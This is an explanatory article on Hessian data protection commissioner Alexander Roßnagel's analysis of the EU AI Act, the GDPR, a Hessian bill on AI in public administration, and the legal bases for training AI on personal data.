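# Alexander Roßnagel on the EU AI Act and data protection law

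## Roßnagel's role and the two laws he compares

Alexander Roßnagel is a German scholar of technology law who has headed the data protection authority of the state of Hesse since 1 March 2021, as Hessian Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (HBDI in German). He has written and testified about the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets rules for artificial intelligence systems according to their risk. Much of what he says is about how the Act fits with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has governed most processing of personal data since 25 May 2018.

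The two laws often apply to the same system at once. An employer who uses AI software to rank job applicants is using a product covered by the AI Act and processing personal data under the GDPR. Roßnagel's criticisms start from such overlaps. He asks whether the AI Act's risk classes cover the uses that endanger fundamental rights, and whether developers and public bodies have permission to use the personal data their systems need. He also has a view on which German authorities should check compliance.

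### Professor and commissioner

Roßnagel came to the office from the University of Kassel, where he taught public law with a focus on technology and the environment. According to the university's profile page, *Prof. Dr. jur. Alexander Roßnagel*, he founded a research centre there for the design of information systems with Klaus David and Udo Winand in 2005. He held a senior professorship from March 2019 to July 2022, which overlapped with his work as commissioner for more than a year.

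The guiding idea of his research is that legal goals such as self-determination or democracy survive in a technical society only if engineers build them into its systems. The Hessian parliament elected him as the state's data protection commissioner on 10 December 2020, for an initial term of five years. In *Alexander Roßnagel wird Datenschutzbeauftragter des Landes Hessen* (2020), a press release from Forum Privatheit, the privacy research network for which he was spokesman, he named data protection by design, an application of this idea, as one of his main aims in office. He argued that if a system cannot technically intrude on a right, nobody has to prohibit, pursue or punish the intrusion.

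Those five years ended at the end of February 2026, but he is still in office. The Hessischer Landtag's *Beschlussprotokoll* (2026), the minutes of the state parliament's digital committee, lists him as commissioner at the committee's meeting on 12 May 2026. An HBDI organisation chart dated 20 August 2026 shows him at the top. Neither document mentions a second election.

The Hessian Commissioner supervises companies and public bodies in the state, investigates complaints, and can issue orders and fines. In his activity report for 2025, *Vierundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Achter Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit*, Roßnagel reported that complaints rose by 58 percent that year, to 6,070, while the number of employees stayed the same. According to heise online's *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches*, AI contributed to the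 increase because people now have chatbots draft their complaints, and opaque or false output from AI systems gives them more to complain about. When Roßnagel discusses who should enforce the AI Act, he knows the practical problems at first hand, but he also has an interest in the answer, because it affects the tasks, and by extension the budget, of an authority like his own.

From 16 May to 31 December 2024, Roßnagel also chaired the Data Protection Conference (Datenschutzkonferenz), the joint body of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities. The chair normally changes each January, but that year's chair, Imke Sommer of Bremen, left after a few weeks to head her state's court of audit. The members elected Hesse in her place on 29 January, and Schleswig-Holstein stood in for the spring before Roßnagel took over (Datenschutzkonferenz 2024). He had agreed at his colleagues' urging,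 "spontaneously and without preparation", as he put it in the HBDI's activity report for 2024, *Dreiundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Siebter Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit* (2025). Tobias Keber of Baden-Württemberg holds the chair in 2026.

### Where he speaks for himself

Roßnagel has publicly expressed his views on the AI Act in several forms, not all of which carry the same weight. In his testimony of 6 November 2025 to the Hessian parliament, he spoke as commissioner, in his own name. The parliament could change Hessian law but not the AI Act, which matters when he turns from faults in the Act to remedies that a German state could adopt.

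The activity reports are also his own. He writes them in the first person and signs the preface. Article 59 of the GDPR and Hessian law require him to report to the state parliament and government on each calendar year and to suggest improvements. Parliament then debates the report. The Hessischer Landtag's *Plenarprotokoll* (2026) lists him among the speakers on the report for 2024, along with members of several parties and the minister Roman Poseck. The reports are good evidence of what his authority did and what he thinks, but they are not neutral surveys of the law, and he does not present them as such. His preface to the report for 2025 gives a purpose that the previous year's did not, which is to influence practice in favour of fundamental rights and democracy.

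Roßnagel makes his scholarly arguments in his journal articles. These do not independently support the reports, because he wrote both and cites himself. In the report for 2025, for example, he supports his reading of a European judgment on anonymous data by citing his own 2024 article in the journal *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit*.

Papers of the Data Protection Conference state a collective position, not necessarily Roßnagel's own. He describes the chair's job as bringing positions closer together and finding compromises, so a joint resolution shows what the authorities could all accept, which may be less than he wanted, or something else. The conference issued its resolution on national responsibilities under the AI Act on 3 May 2024 and its guidance on AI and data protection on 6 May, both before he became chair. Sometimes his contribution is easier to identify. He says, for instance,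 that the conference defined "scientific research" on the basis of his preparatory work, though the adopted text is still the conference's.

The same caution applies at the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities of the EU agree on how to apply the GDPR. In an opinion of 18 December 2024, the board answered four questions from the Irish authority about AI models, including whether large language models contain personal data and whether a breach of data protection law during training makes the later use of a model unlawful. As chair of the conference, Roßnagel coordinated the German position, and he reports that he took an active part in the argument over its content, but the opinion is that of the board, on which Germany has one vote.

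### The AI Act

The AI Act is built like a product safety law. It places most duties on the *provider*, the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for private purposes. In the example of the job applicants, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. But an employer who puts its own brand on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties.

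The risk class determines how strict those duties are. The Act prohibits some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring and scraping facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk AI systems are legal but subject to the strictest requirements. Some lower-risk systems carry only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's users must be able to learn that they are dealing with a machine, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. Most other systems face hardly any specific duties. General-purpose models, the large models on which many applications run, have separate rules that do not depend on these classes.

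The high-risk class matters most for what follows, and there are two routes into it. One runs through existing product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU legislation listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and if that legislation requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that steers a medical device can qualify in this way. The other route runs through the use. Annex III lists eight areas:

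- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- access to essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The annex names particular uses within each area, so a system is not high-risk merely because a school or a police force has bought it. Even a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider makes that judgment and must document it. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exception.

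Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system suitably accurate and secure. Before the system goes on sale, they must also show that it meets these requirements. For most uses in Annex III, providers assess this themselves. Deployers have fewer duties, including following the instructions for use and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

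Because the rules rely heavily on providers' own assessments, later checks by national authorities, known as *market surveillance*, are important. These authorities can demand documents, test systems, order corrections and take a system off the market. Each EU member state designates its own authorities. Germany chose the Federal Network Agency, a federal regulator, as its main one, a choice Roßnagel partly disputes.

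The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two stages for high-risk systems, as part of a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. Under the proposal, the duties would begin once technical standards and similar aids were ready, and no later than the dates in the right-hand column.

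| Rules | Start under the 2024 text | Latest start under the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models, national authorities | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The prohibitions and the rules for general-purpose models therefore already applied when Roßnagel testified in November 2025, but the high-risk duties did not yet apply. In spring 2026, heise online still described the omnibus as an ongoing reform. That amendment determines whether the duties for Annex III systems have applied since August 2026, so only the first two rows of the table are settled.

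### The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive

The GDPR, by contrast, regulates what someone does with information about people, whatever tool they use. It places its duties on the *controller*, who decides why and how to process the data. Making the software does not by itself make someone a controller. The AI Act reaches further in this respect, and in a resolution of 12 December 2025 the Data Protection Conference called for a reform of the GDPR that would make IT manufacturers responsible too.

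Any processing of personal data needs a *legal basis*. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six, including consent, the performance of a contract, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interests that outweigh those of the person concerned. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when they carry out their tasks. They normally need a law that assigns them the task they process the data for, so it is usually up to parliaments to provide the legal basis.

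Besides having a legal basis, controllers must follow the principle of data minimisation, which limits them to data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for their purpose. People can demand that a controller rectify false data about them and, under certain conditions, erase data altogether. These rights are much harder to apply to a language model than to a customer file, because the model has no separate entry to correct or delete. In the activity report for 2024, Roßnagel made the general point that the authorities have to apply "old" rules, written for deterministic IT systems, to new kinds of processing that those rules do not directly fit.

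Article 9 prohibits processing *special categories of data* unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. These categories include health data, political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin and biometric data used to identify someone. A controller needs such an exception in addition to an ordinary legal basis.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions permitted by a law that also protects the person. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still insist on human intervention and contest the decision. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice held, in a case against the state of Hesse, that a credit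 agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so it matters a great deal to developers whether their data count as personal. The law on this question changed recently. On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice decided a dispute over creditors' submissions in the winding-up of a Spanish bank. The EU body in charge had replaced the names with random codes and passed the submissions to the accounting firm Deloitte, which could not trace them to anyone. In the activity report for 2025, Roßnagel takes the judgment to mean that the same data can be personal for one controller and anonymous for another, depending on each one's means of identifying people. Data can also become personal again when they pass to someone who can link them to a person. He expects the judgment to make processing anonymous data considerably easier.

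Police and criminal justice authorities work mostly under a third law, the Law Enforcement Directive (Directive (EU) 2016/680). It covers the processing of personal data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crimes, to carry out criminal penalties, and to guard against threats to public security. It needs national legislation to take effect, which in Germany means federal and state law. Whether the directive applies depends on the purpose of the processing as well as the authority. A police force falls under it when searching images for a suspect, but under the GDPR when managing its own staff files.

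### Article 2(7)

Roßnagel criticises Article 2(7) of the AI Act, which sets out how the Act relates to data protection law. EU law on data protection, privacy and the confidentiality of communications continues to apply to personal data processed in connection with the rights and duties in the Act. The Act does not affect the GDPR, the Law Enforcement Directive, or the parallel rules for the EU's own institutions and for electronic communications.

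In the 2024 text, the paragraph leaves two of the Act's own provisions unaffected. Article 10(5) allows providers of high-risk systems, exceptionally and under strict conditions, to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. Article 59 allows developers to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only in a regulatory sandbox (a test environment under official supervision) and only for certain AI systems in the public interest.

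## The risk-based approach and gaps in protecting fundamental rights

In 2025 the Greens, an opposition party in the Hessian parliament, introduced a bill on how the state's authorities may use AI. Parliament's digital committee heard seven witnesses on the bill on 6 November, and Roßnagel spoke first. The hearing's transcript is the Hessischer Landtag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2025). Nine days earlier he had sent the committee a written statement, which is published with those of other invited bodies in the Hessischer Landtag's *Ausschussvorlage DDA 21/2* (2025). His testimony and written statement differ in places, and the written statement is usually more careful.

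The bill would commit authorities to seven principles from an EU expert group's ethics guidelines and direct them to use AI wherever it improves their work. Officials could have AI prepare a decision if they checked the result for plausibility. Software could decide alone where the law leaves no room for discretion. Authorities would have to enter their AI systems in a transparency register, and people could demand that a human redo a decision made by AI (the *AI objection*, or KI-Rüge). The bill would also permit authorities to train AI on personal data and put Roßnagel's office in charge of supervision.

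### What makes a system high-risk

At the hearing, Roßnagel said that Article 7(1)(b) of the AI Act contains the criterion for a high-risk AI system. As he paraphrased it, such systems carry a risk of harm to health and safety and have adverse effects on fundamental rights. He inferred that an authority already responsible for fundamental rights is best suited to supervise these systems.

But Article 6, not Article 7, classifies systems as high-risk, by reference to the lists in Annex I and Annex III, which lists high-risk uses. A system with a listed use can be exempt if its risk is low, but a system outside both lists is not classified as high-risk even if it is dangerous. Article 7 empowers the European Commission to add uses to Annex III. Under paragraph 1(b), a new use must endanger health and safety *or* fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed.

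Roßnagel's "and" also excludes much of Annex I. Software that controls a lift's brakes can be high-risk because people could be crushed, even if it processes no personal data and makes no decisions about anyone. Life and physical integrity are fundamental rights too, but on that reading nearly all product safety law protects fundamental rights, and it no longer follows that a data protection authority is the natural supervisor.

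This looks more like a simplification in a spoken answer than a settled view, because his written statement refers to high-risk systems "within the meaning of Article 6". It also matters little in a debate about public authorities, whose high-risk systems mostly come under Annex III. Philipp Richter, who spoke for the data protection commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate, made the same point more precisely. He said legislators listed high-risk systems because of the decisions they affect, such as who gets a job, passes an exam or receives social benefits, and not because they calculate more dangerously than other systems.

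Roßnagel's reading suggests that danger to fundamental rights is enough to make a use of AI high-risk. This correctly explains why most uses are in Annex III, but as a definition it omits a condition, because the Commission can add uses only within the eight areas that the annex already contains. Building permits, for example, are not on the list. A wrongful refusal can cost a landowner a great deal, but that does not make software that decides on permits high-risk. If danger to fundamental rights were enough, there would be a good case for including it.

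### Whether the AI Act regulates use

Roßnagel's more important claim, made at the hearing, is that the AI Act "does not regulate the use of AI at all". He concluded that there is great legal uncertainty about where authorities may use AI and under what conditions. In his written statement, he argued more narrowly that the Act regulates AI as a product, including its operation, but leaves open whether authorities may or should use it and what conditions they must observe.

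The spoken version is wrong, because the Act also regulates how AI systems are used. Article 5 prohibits using certain systems as well as selling them. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions, oversee the system, keep its logs, and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. If a high-risk system must be registered in the EU database and isn't, public authorities may not use it. Under Article 27, public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. They have to describe who will be affected, what harm could result and what they will do if it occurs, and then notify the market surveillance authority.

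In his written statement, Roßnagel cites the duty in Article 26(11) to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. He also says that the assessment under Article 27 will force an authority to protect those affected or modify its system. He understates the Act in one place, where he writes that among deployers, only EU bodies must register in the European database. The English text of Article 49(3) names public authorities as well.

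The narrower claim, that none of these duties gives an authority permission to use AI for a particular task, holds up better. Under Recital 63, which Roßnagel cites, a system's high-risk classification does not make its use lawful under other EU or national law. Article 27 requires an authority to examine the risks but sets no level at which it must abandon the project. A benefits office could comply with every article of the Act and still not know whether German law allows its software to refuse an application. Roßnagel also argues on constitutional grounds that Hesse lacked the necessary rules for AI, because in Germany parliament itself must settle questions that are essential to fundamental rights.

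Local authorities saw less uncertainty. In written statements to the Hessischer Landtag, the Hessischer Städtetag, an association of cities, said that existing law already permits AI in principle, and the association of towns and municipalities called the bill unnecessary. It noted that Roßnagel, in his own activity report for 2024, had listed uses of AI in courts and administration without questioning whether they were allowed. At the hearing, Markus Fuchs of the AfD asked Roßnagel whether current use was unlawful. He replied that drafting notices or summarising meetings is normally no problem, but that authorities need a statute if they process personal data to prepare or issue a binding decision. This limits the uncertainty to a much smaller area than his opening remarks suggested, although mistakes in that area harm individuals most.

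He identified another gap in Article 5, which bans certain practices but does not determine what happens to administrative decisions based on them. Section 7 of the bill would make such decisions void and forbid authorities to use the information. Roßnagel approved, because weighing each case separately would create uncertainty and weaken a strict ban. Rolf Schwartmann and Moritz Köhler of the Cologne university TH Köln found the drafting unclear. They wrote that if section 7 also covered the exceptions to the ban on real-time biometric identification, Hesse could not make sensible use of the technology even where the AI Act permits it. Roßnagel's statement suggests a solution, since special laws for the police would take precedence over the bill.

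### Real-time biometric identification in Frankfurt

Real-time biometric identification compares people in live camera footage with stored data, such as photographs, to find a particular person, so it also affects everyone else who walks past the camera. The AI Act regulates this use more closely than almost any other. Police may use the technology in public spaces only to find certain victims and missing people, avert terrorist attacks and other grave threats, or locate suspects in specified serious crimes. Even then, the member state must first pass a law permitting it, the police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, and a court or independent authority must approve each use.

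Hesse has passed such a law. Section 14 of its police act, which the HBDI reprints in the activity report for 2025, allows police to search for people who pose a threat of a terrorist offence, for missing people, and for victims of kidnapping, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. It does not include the AI Act's third exception, for suspects. Each search must be strictly necessary, limited in time and place, and ordered by a judge, and officers must log it and give reasons. In an emergency the police can start without an order but must apply for one within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete all data and results.

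Frankfurt's police have used these powers since July 2025 in a pilot project in the Bahnhofsviertel, the district around the main station. They consulted Roßnagel under a state rule for data processing that poses a high risk to people's rights. He commented on the impact assessments, signs for passers-by, logging, deletion, access rights, the software and the future requirements of the AI Act, among other things. He concluded that there were no decisive data protection objections, assuming the police would take his comments into account.

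That clearance applies only to the pilot, and Roßnagel notes that the consultation was neither a full review of the documents nor comprehensive advice. He also cannot assess individual searches, because that is up to the courts. For any regular use, he wants the police to identify the open data protection questions systematically, answer them during the pilot and evaluate the results. His chapter gives no figures on how many people the cameras scanned or how often the software picked out the wrong person, the numbers one would most want before making the system permanent.

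The Frankfurt case counts against the claim that the AI Act leaves use unregulated. The Act determined what the police could search for and who had to approve the search, but it left Hesse free to decide whether to allow the technology at all. Franziska Seidel of D64, a digital policy association, urged the committee to use that freedom and set stricter rules for the police than the Act requires.

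### A benefit refused by software

The AI Act contains nothing as detailed for most administrative decisions. Suppose Hesse pays a heating grant to everyone below a fixed income limit. The limit leaves officials no discretion, so the bill would allow software to decide applications alone. A woman applies, and the software wrongly counts a one-off back payment as regular income. It places her above the limit and sends her a refusal without anyone at the office having looked at her file.

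According to Roßnagel, Hesse lacks the law that Article 22 of the GDPR would require for this. Section 35a of Hesse's administrative procedure act lets authorities fully automate a decision only if another law provides for it. Roßnagel also doubts that legislators had machine learning in mind when they created that rule in 2016. A conventional program always gives the same output for the same input, but a system that works with learned probabilities may not. By passing the bill, parliament would accept responsibility for that risk.

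Roßnagel told the committee that if AI only assists, an official remains responsible for the decision, and the woman can raise her own points with that official. If software decides alone, responsibility lies with whoever developed or deployed it, and he said that the individual then has no means of legal protection left in the specific case. This goes too far, because she could still challenge the refusal in court, and the bill expressly preserves other remedies. The Hessischer Landkreistag, the association of Hessian counties, made the same point in its written statement. But she does lose an official who considers her circumstances before the decision. As Richter pointed out, many areas of German administration have also abolished the internal review that used to come before a lawsuit, which leaves her with the expense and trouble of going to court over a grant.

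Roßnagel's contrast also holds only if officials do more than sign off on the software's result. Richter warned that people tend to accept computer results unchecked, especially in understaffed offices, and proposed a checklist that officials would have to complete and document. Roßnagel thought the plausibility check in the bill would largely suffice to keep AI from effectively making the decision. Schwartmann and Köhler considered the check adequate in many cases, but they cited a 2022 judgment of the European Court of Justice to argue that officials using machine learning must sometimes weigh the case themselves.

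The AI objection would give the woman such a person after the fact. The refusal notice would have to state that the authority used AI, since otherwise she would not know that she could object. She would then have one month to object and would not need to give reasons. Once she objected, the law would treat the refusal as if the authority had never notified her of it. An official would have to make a new decision without leaving any of it to AI. That official could ask about the back payment and approve the grant. If the official also refused the grant, she could challenge the new refusal in the usual way. She could also use another formal remedy from the start, but she could then no longer make the AI objection.

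The remedy would apply to every fully automated administrative decision, whatever the system's risk class, so it would also help the landowner whose building permit falls outside Annex III, if the decision involved no discretion. It would also cover decisions that humans make with the help of high-risk or profiling systems. Roßnagel wanted to exclude those where the system poses little risk, because he doubted that the GDPR allows Hesse to cover them.

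Roßnagel bases the AI objection on Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR, the exception for decisions permitted by law. This exception requires suitable safeguards but does not list them, and the right to human intervention in Article 22(3) applies only to decisions based on a contract or consent. He therefore relies on recital 71, which recommends human intervention and the right to contest the decision "in any case". This is a good argument for some form of human review, but it does not show that the GDPR requires the AI objection specifically, since recitals guide interpretation without creating duties of their own. An ordinary internal review by a human might be enough where an authority still has one.

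The AI Act itself would help the woman less. Under Article 85, anyone can complain to the market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. Roßnagel points out that such complaints serve to enforce the Act in general, and that the authority has discretion over how to respond. A complaint would not overturn the refusal she received. Article 86, which he mentions neither in his statement nor at the hearing, comes closer to what she needs. It covers most kinds of Annex III system and entitles people to an explanation when a decision based on one has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The office would have to explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. She might discover the mistake about her income from this explanation, but Article 86 does not oblige anyone to correct it.

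### Delay and bureaucracy

Critics of the AI objection most often complained that it would slow everything down. The Städtetag feared a flood of objections and uncertainty in procedures with deadlines, such as subsidies and building permits. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, warned that people would object for tactical reasons and that investors could no longer rely on official decisions. It asked for short deadlines, conditions for objecting and penalties for abuse. The consultancy House of Policy expected officials to do the same work twice, because the bill already requires them to document why they follow an AI recommendation.

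Roßnagel conceded that some people would object merely because a decision was automated. He said the delay had to be accepted for the sake of transparency and control, but expected objections to be rare enough that automation would still save time overall. That could hold even if objections were common. If a decision takes an official an hour by hand and five minutes with automation, the average is 35 minutes when half of all applicants object.

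His evidence that objections would be rare is weaker. He compared them with the 4,000 to 5,000 data protection complaints his office receives each year, which he called few given how much personal data people and organisations in Hesse process every day. But the total for 2025 was over 6,000, and chatbots could draft an objection that needs no reasons even more easily than a complaint. Parycek added in the Hessischer Landtag transcript that Austria pays family benefits automatically and very few people query the result. But those people are receiving money, so their behaviour is little guide to how people would respond to refusals.

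Tactical delay is a danger mainly when a decision imposes a burden. The woman has no reason to postpone her grant, and a builder would not object to receiving a permit. But someone who has to pay a fee or demolish a shed could gain a month or more by objecting on the last possible day. Roßnagel acknowledged this possibility. He also asked what would happen if the authority had already enforced a decision that the law then treats as never notified, which the bill does not settle. The Landkreistag suggested limiting the remedy to burdensome decisions that seriously affect fundamental rights. This would reduce the number of objections but keep many of the cases in which people benefit from delay.

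The Greens copied the AI objection almost word for word from a Schleswig-Holstein law of March 2022. Roßnagel told the committee that nobody there had used it in about two years, although the law was by then more than three and a half years old. He presumed this was because Schleswig-Holstein was not yet making the kind of automated decisions to which the objection applies, but admitted that he did not know. If he is right, we cannot judge from Schleswig-Holstein's experience how useful or burdensome the objection is.

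The bill's prospects looked poor by the end of the hearing. Seidel welcomed the AI objection but advised against a separate state law in this form, because it would overlap with EU rules and the planned federal law. Michelle Kraft of the CDU and Bijan Kaffenberger of the SPD, whose parties govern Hesse together, said they agreed with her. It is unclear what happened to the bill afterwards.

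## Missing permissions for using personal data in AI

A majority of the digital committee has since rejected the Greens' bill, as Roßnagel notes in the HBDI's report for 2025. He still thinks Hesse needs a law on AI in public administration, mainly because of data protection. Early in his testimony, he told the committee that the EU legislator had regulated data protection in AI systems "badly, or more precisely, not at all", and had thereby created many obstacles for AI. Although he is a data protection commissioner, he wants rules that let authorities use AI without breaking the law, which in places would mean loosening the GDPR's requirements.

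He makes the argument briefly in the Hessischer Landtag transcript and at more length in his report:

1. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected.
2. The GDPR contains no rules specific to AI.
3. Some of its general duties conflict with AI, or are impossible to fulfil in some AI systems.
4. It lacks permissions that AI requires, above all for authorities that train language models on personal data.

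Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from the two exceptions in that paragraph. The GDPR has no rules specific to AI, but this shows little by itself. It has none specific to smart doorbells either, and nobody needs them if the general rules work. Roßnagel's argument therefore depends on whether the GDPR's general duties and permissions work for AI.

### Duties that fit language models poorly

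Roßnagel said at the hearing that the principle of data minimisation could conflict with AI, but in his report he writes that it does. The milder claim is easier to defend, because Article 5 of the GDPR limits data to what is necessary for a purpose and sets no maximum quantity. If a model works only after training on a million documents, the principle permits using that many, but the developer must still ask whether the model needs the names in them.

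Rectification and erasure are harder, since a language model has no separate entries to correct or delete. A developer could retrain the model without one person's data, but could hardly do so after every complaint.

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) offers a partial remedy. The Data Protection Conference published guidance on it in October 2025, with help from Roßnagel's office. A RAG system keeps documents in a separate database and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and adds them to the question before the language model processes it. The model then mainly puts the answer into words. If a document contains a mistake about someone, the authority can correct or delete it in the database. A smaller model is often enough for this, and it memorises less of its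 training data.

Roßnagel's office wrote its chapter on RAG with the help of a RAG system that the Hessian administration is testing. But RAG does not remove personal data that the model absorbed in its original training, or settle whether that training was lawful. Roßnagel therefore wants a Hessian law to determine how people can exercise their rights within the limits of what AI allows.

### Training a model on case files

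Suppose the office that pays the heating grant wants to train a language model to draft its decisions, using ten years of case files. The files contain names, incomes and family circumstances, and some include a doctor's letter explaining why the applicant needs a warm flat. The office collected this data to decide on applications, so it must find a legal basis for using it to train a model.

An energy company that wanted to train a model on its customers' letters could try to rely on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. It would have to show that its interest is lawful, that the training requires the data, and that the customers' interests do not outweigh its own. The European Data Protection Board's opinion of December 2024 does not rule out this legal basis for AI models. The office cannot rely on legitimate interests because it is a public authority.

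Consent would not help much either. Applicants who depend on the office for money are hardly free to refuse, and they could withdraw their consent later. The German lawyers' association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) points out in its *Stellungnahme zu den Bestimmungen über künstliche Intelligenz im Digitalomnibuspaket* (2026) that a developer can then delete the data from the training set, but can hardly delete them from a model that has memorised them.

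The remaining possible legal basis is § 3 of the Hessian data protection act, which permits public bodies to process personal data when necessary for their tasks. It is hard to call the training necessary, because the office has managed for years without a model, though it could argue that the model helps it pay grants efficiently and that this is part of its task. Applicants also can't tell from such a general clause that their files may be used for training.

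Roßnagel described reliance on § 3 as "riding on a razor blade". He said the point was highly disputed, no court had ruled on it, and anyone who wants legal certainty should avoid the argument. This is good advice, but it does not show that § 3 is insufficient. In his report he makes the stronger claim that new permissions are needed for AI to be lawful at all, and to establish that he would need to refute the broad reading of § 3.

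His case is stronger for the doctors' letters because they contain health data, so the office also needs an exception under Article 9. The obvious candidate is Article 9(2)(g), which requires a law that serves a substantial public interest. The law must also be proportionate to its aim, respect the essence of the right to data protection, and contain suitable and specific safeguards for the people concerned. A clause as general as § 3 could hardly meet that standard.

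Roßnagel told the committee that a suitable law could let authorities train AI even on health data or data from the domestic intelligence service. He is right only if parliament can justify the particular use. Detecting diseases earlier is a much better reason for using medical records than drafting grant decisions faster. Richter recommended separate training rules for the police and the intelligence service, because the bill's general permission would otherwise have covered both. In his report, Roßnagel also calls for exceptions in these fields.

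### State laws as a remedy

The GDPR lets member states, and in Germany the federal states, specify when their authorities may process data. Roßnagel points to four states that have used this freedom or plan to:

- Hamburg passed a law in November 2024, of which section 13 permits authorities to use AI systems and sets conditions. At the hearing he said that it covers training as well.
- Schleswig-Holstein has had the AI objection since 2022. This gives people a remedy, but does not give authorities permission to use data.
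- Baden-Württemberg's government adopted the most detailed draft in September 2025. It has separate permissions for using AI, training it and anonymising data, and also deals with rectification, erasure and AI in employment.
- Berlin was still preparing rules on permissions and safeguards.

Of the two laws already in force, only Hamburg's would help the heating grant office. Baden-Württemberg's draft comes closest to what Roßnagel wants for Hesse. He would expressly permit training and use, but authorities would first have to anonymise or pseudonymise the data. They could use personal data only if the training would otherwise be ineffective or take disproportionate effort. In that case, they could reuse data they had lawfully collected for another purpose. A separate provision would cover special categories of personal data.

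The exception for disproportionate effort could easily become the norm. Removing every identifying detail from ten years of letters is always a lot of work, and the more files an office wants to use, the better its excuse. A law would need to specify how much effort an office must make.

Roßnagel also writes that Article 23 would allow Hesse to restrict both the GDPR's principles and people's rights. Hesse can restrict the rights to rectification and erasure if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. But Article 23 permits restrictions of the principles only as far as they correspond to the rights and obligations in Articles 12 to 22. Data minimisation has no obvious counterpart there, so Hesse probably cannot relax it. The experimentation clause that Roßnagel suggested in his written statement would not help either because, as he told the committee, Hesse can suspend only its own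 law on a trial basis, not the GDPR or the AI Act.

### The AI Act's own data rules

The AI Act contains two permissions to process personal data, so the EU legislator did regulate at least some data protection in AI. Roßnagel quotes recital 63, under which the Act provides no legal basis for processing personal data unless it expressly states otherwise, but he does not discuss the provisions that do state otherwise.

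Article 10(5) of the 2024 text lets providers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. For example, if a system refuses grants to disabled applicants more often than to others, its provider cannot discover this without knowing who is disabled. The provider must first establish that synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, keep them from third parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Recital 70 treats this use of sensitive data as a matter of substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR.

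The Commission's digital omnibus proposed moving this rule to a new Article 4a. Deployers, model providers and providers of systems that are not high-risk could then use it too. Under either version, the permission covers only work on bias. The heating grant office could check whether its model treats sick applicants unfairly, but it could not use their medical letters to train the model to write.

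Article 59, the sandbox rule, comes closer to what the office wants because it covers training. The public interests it lists include the efficiency and quality of public administration, and recital 140 expressly describes the rule as a legal basis. But the conditions are strict. The data must stay in an isolated environment, must not lead to decisions about the people concerned, and must be deleted when the project ends. They must also be necessary to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A model that assesses who is entitled to a grant could qualify, but one that only drafts the letters probably would not.

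"Not at all" is therefore wrong, including about the activity that concerns Roßnagel most. But neither rule gives authorities a general permission to train models outside a sandbox. The Deutscher Anwaltverein also considers Article 10(5) too narrow a basis for developing and operating AI.

### Interpreting the GDPR through the AI Act

Some of Roßnagel's colleagues think the existing law can do more than he allows. In autumn 2025, two members of the Hamburg data protection authority and two from Schleswig-Holstein published a draft discussion paper, "The Bridge Blueprint". According to the HmbBfDI's announcement, *Eine Brücke zwischen DSGVO und KI-VO* (2025), the AI Act's concrete technical duties can give content to the GDPR's abstract principles. Hamburg's commissioner Thomas Fuchs (2025), one of the four, says the AI Act leaves the GDPR *unberührt* (unaffected) but not *unbeeinflusst* (uninfluenced).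 He thinks a uniform and legally certain framework is possible without reforming the GDPR.

The Bundesrechtsanwaltskammer's *Stellungnahme Nr. 55/2025 zum Bridge Blueprint* (2025), a comment by the German Federal Bar, reproduces the draft. The *Bridge Blueprint* argues that people can reasonably expect AI products on the European market to comply with the law, and that anyone who uses AI therefore has a legitimate interest in processing the data needed to comply with the AI Act, for instance to check whether a system is high-risk. It reads Article 10(5) as defining a substantial public interest in preventing discrimination, arguing that otherwise Article 9 of the GDPR, which exists partly to prevent discrimination, would stop developers from finding it. On rectification and erasure, it favours having controllers block unlawful outputs over trying to alter the model.

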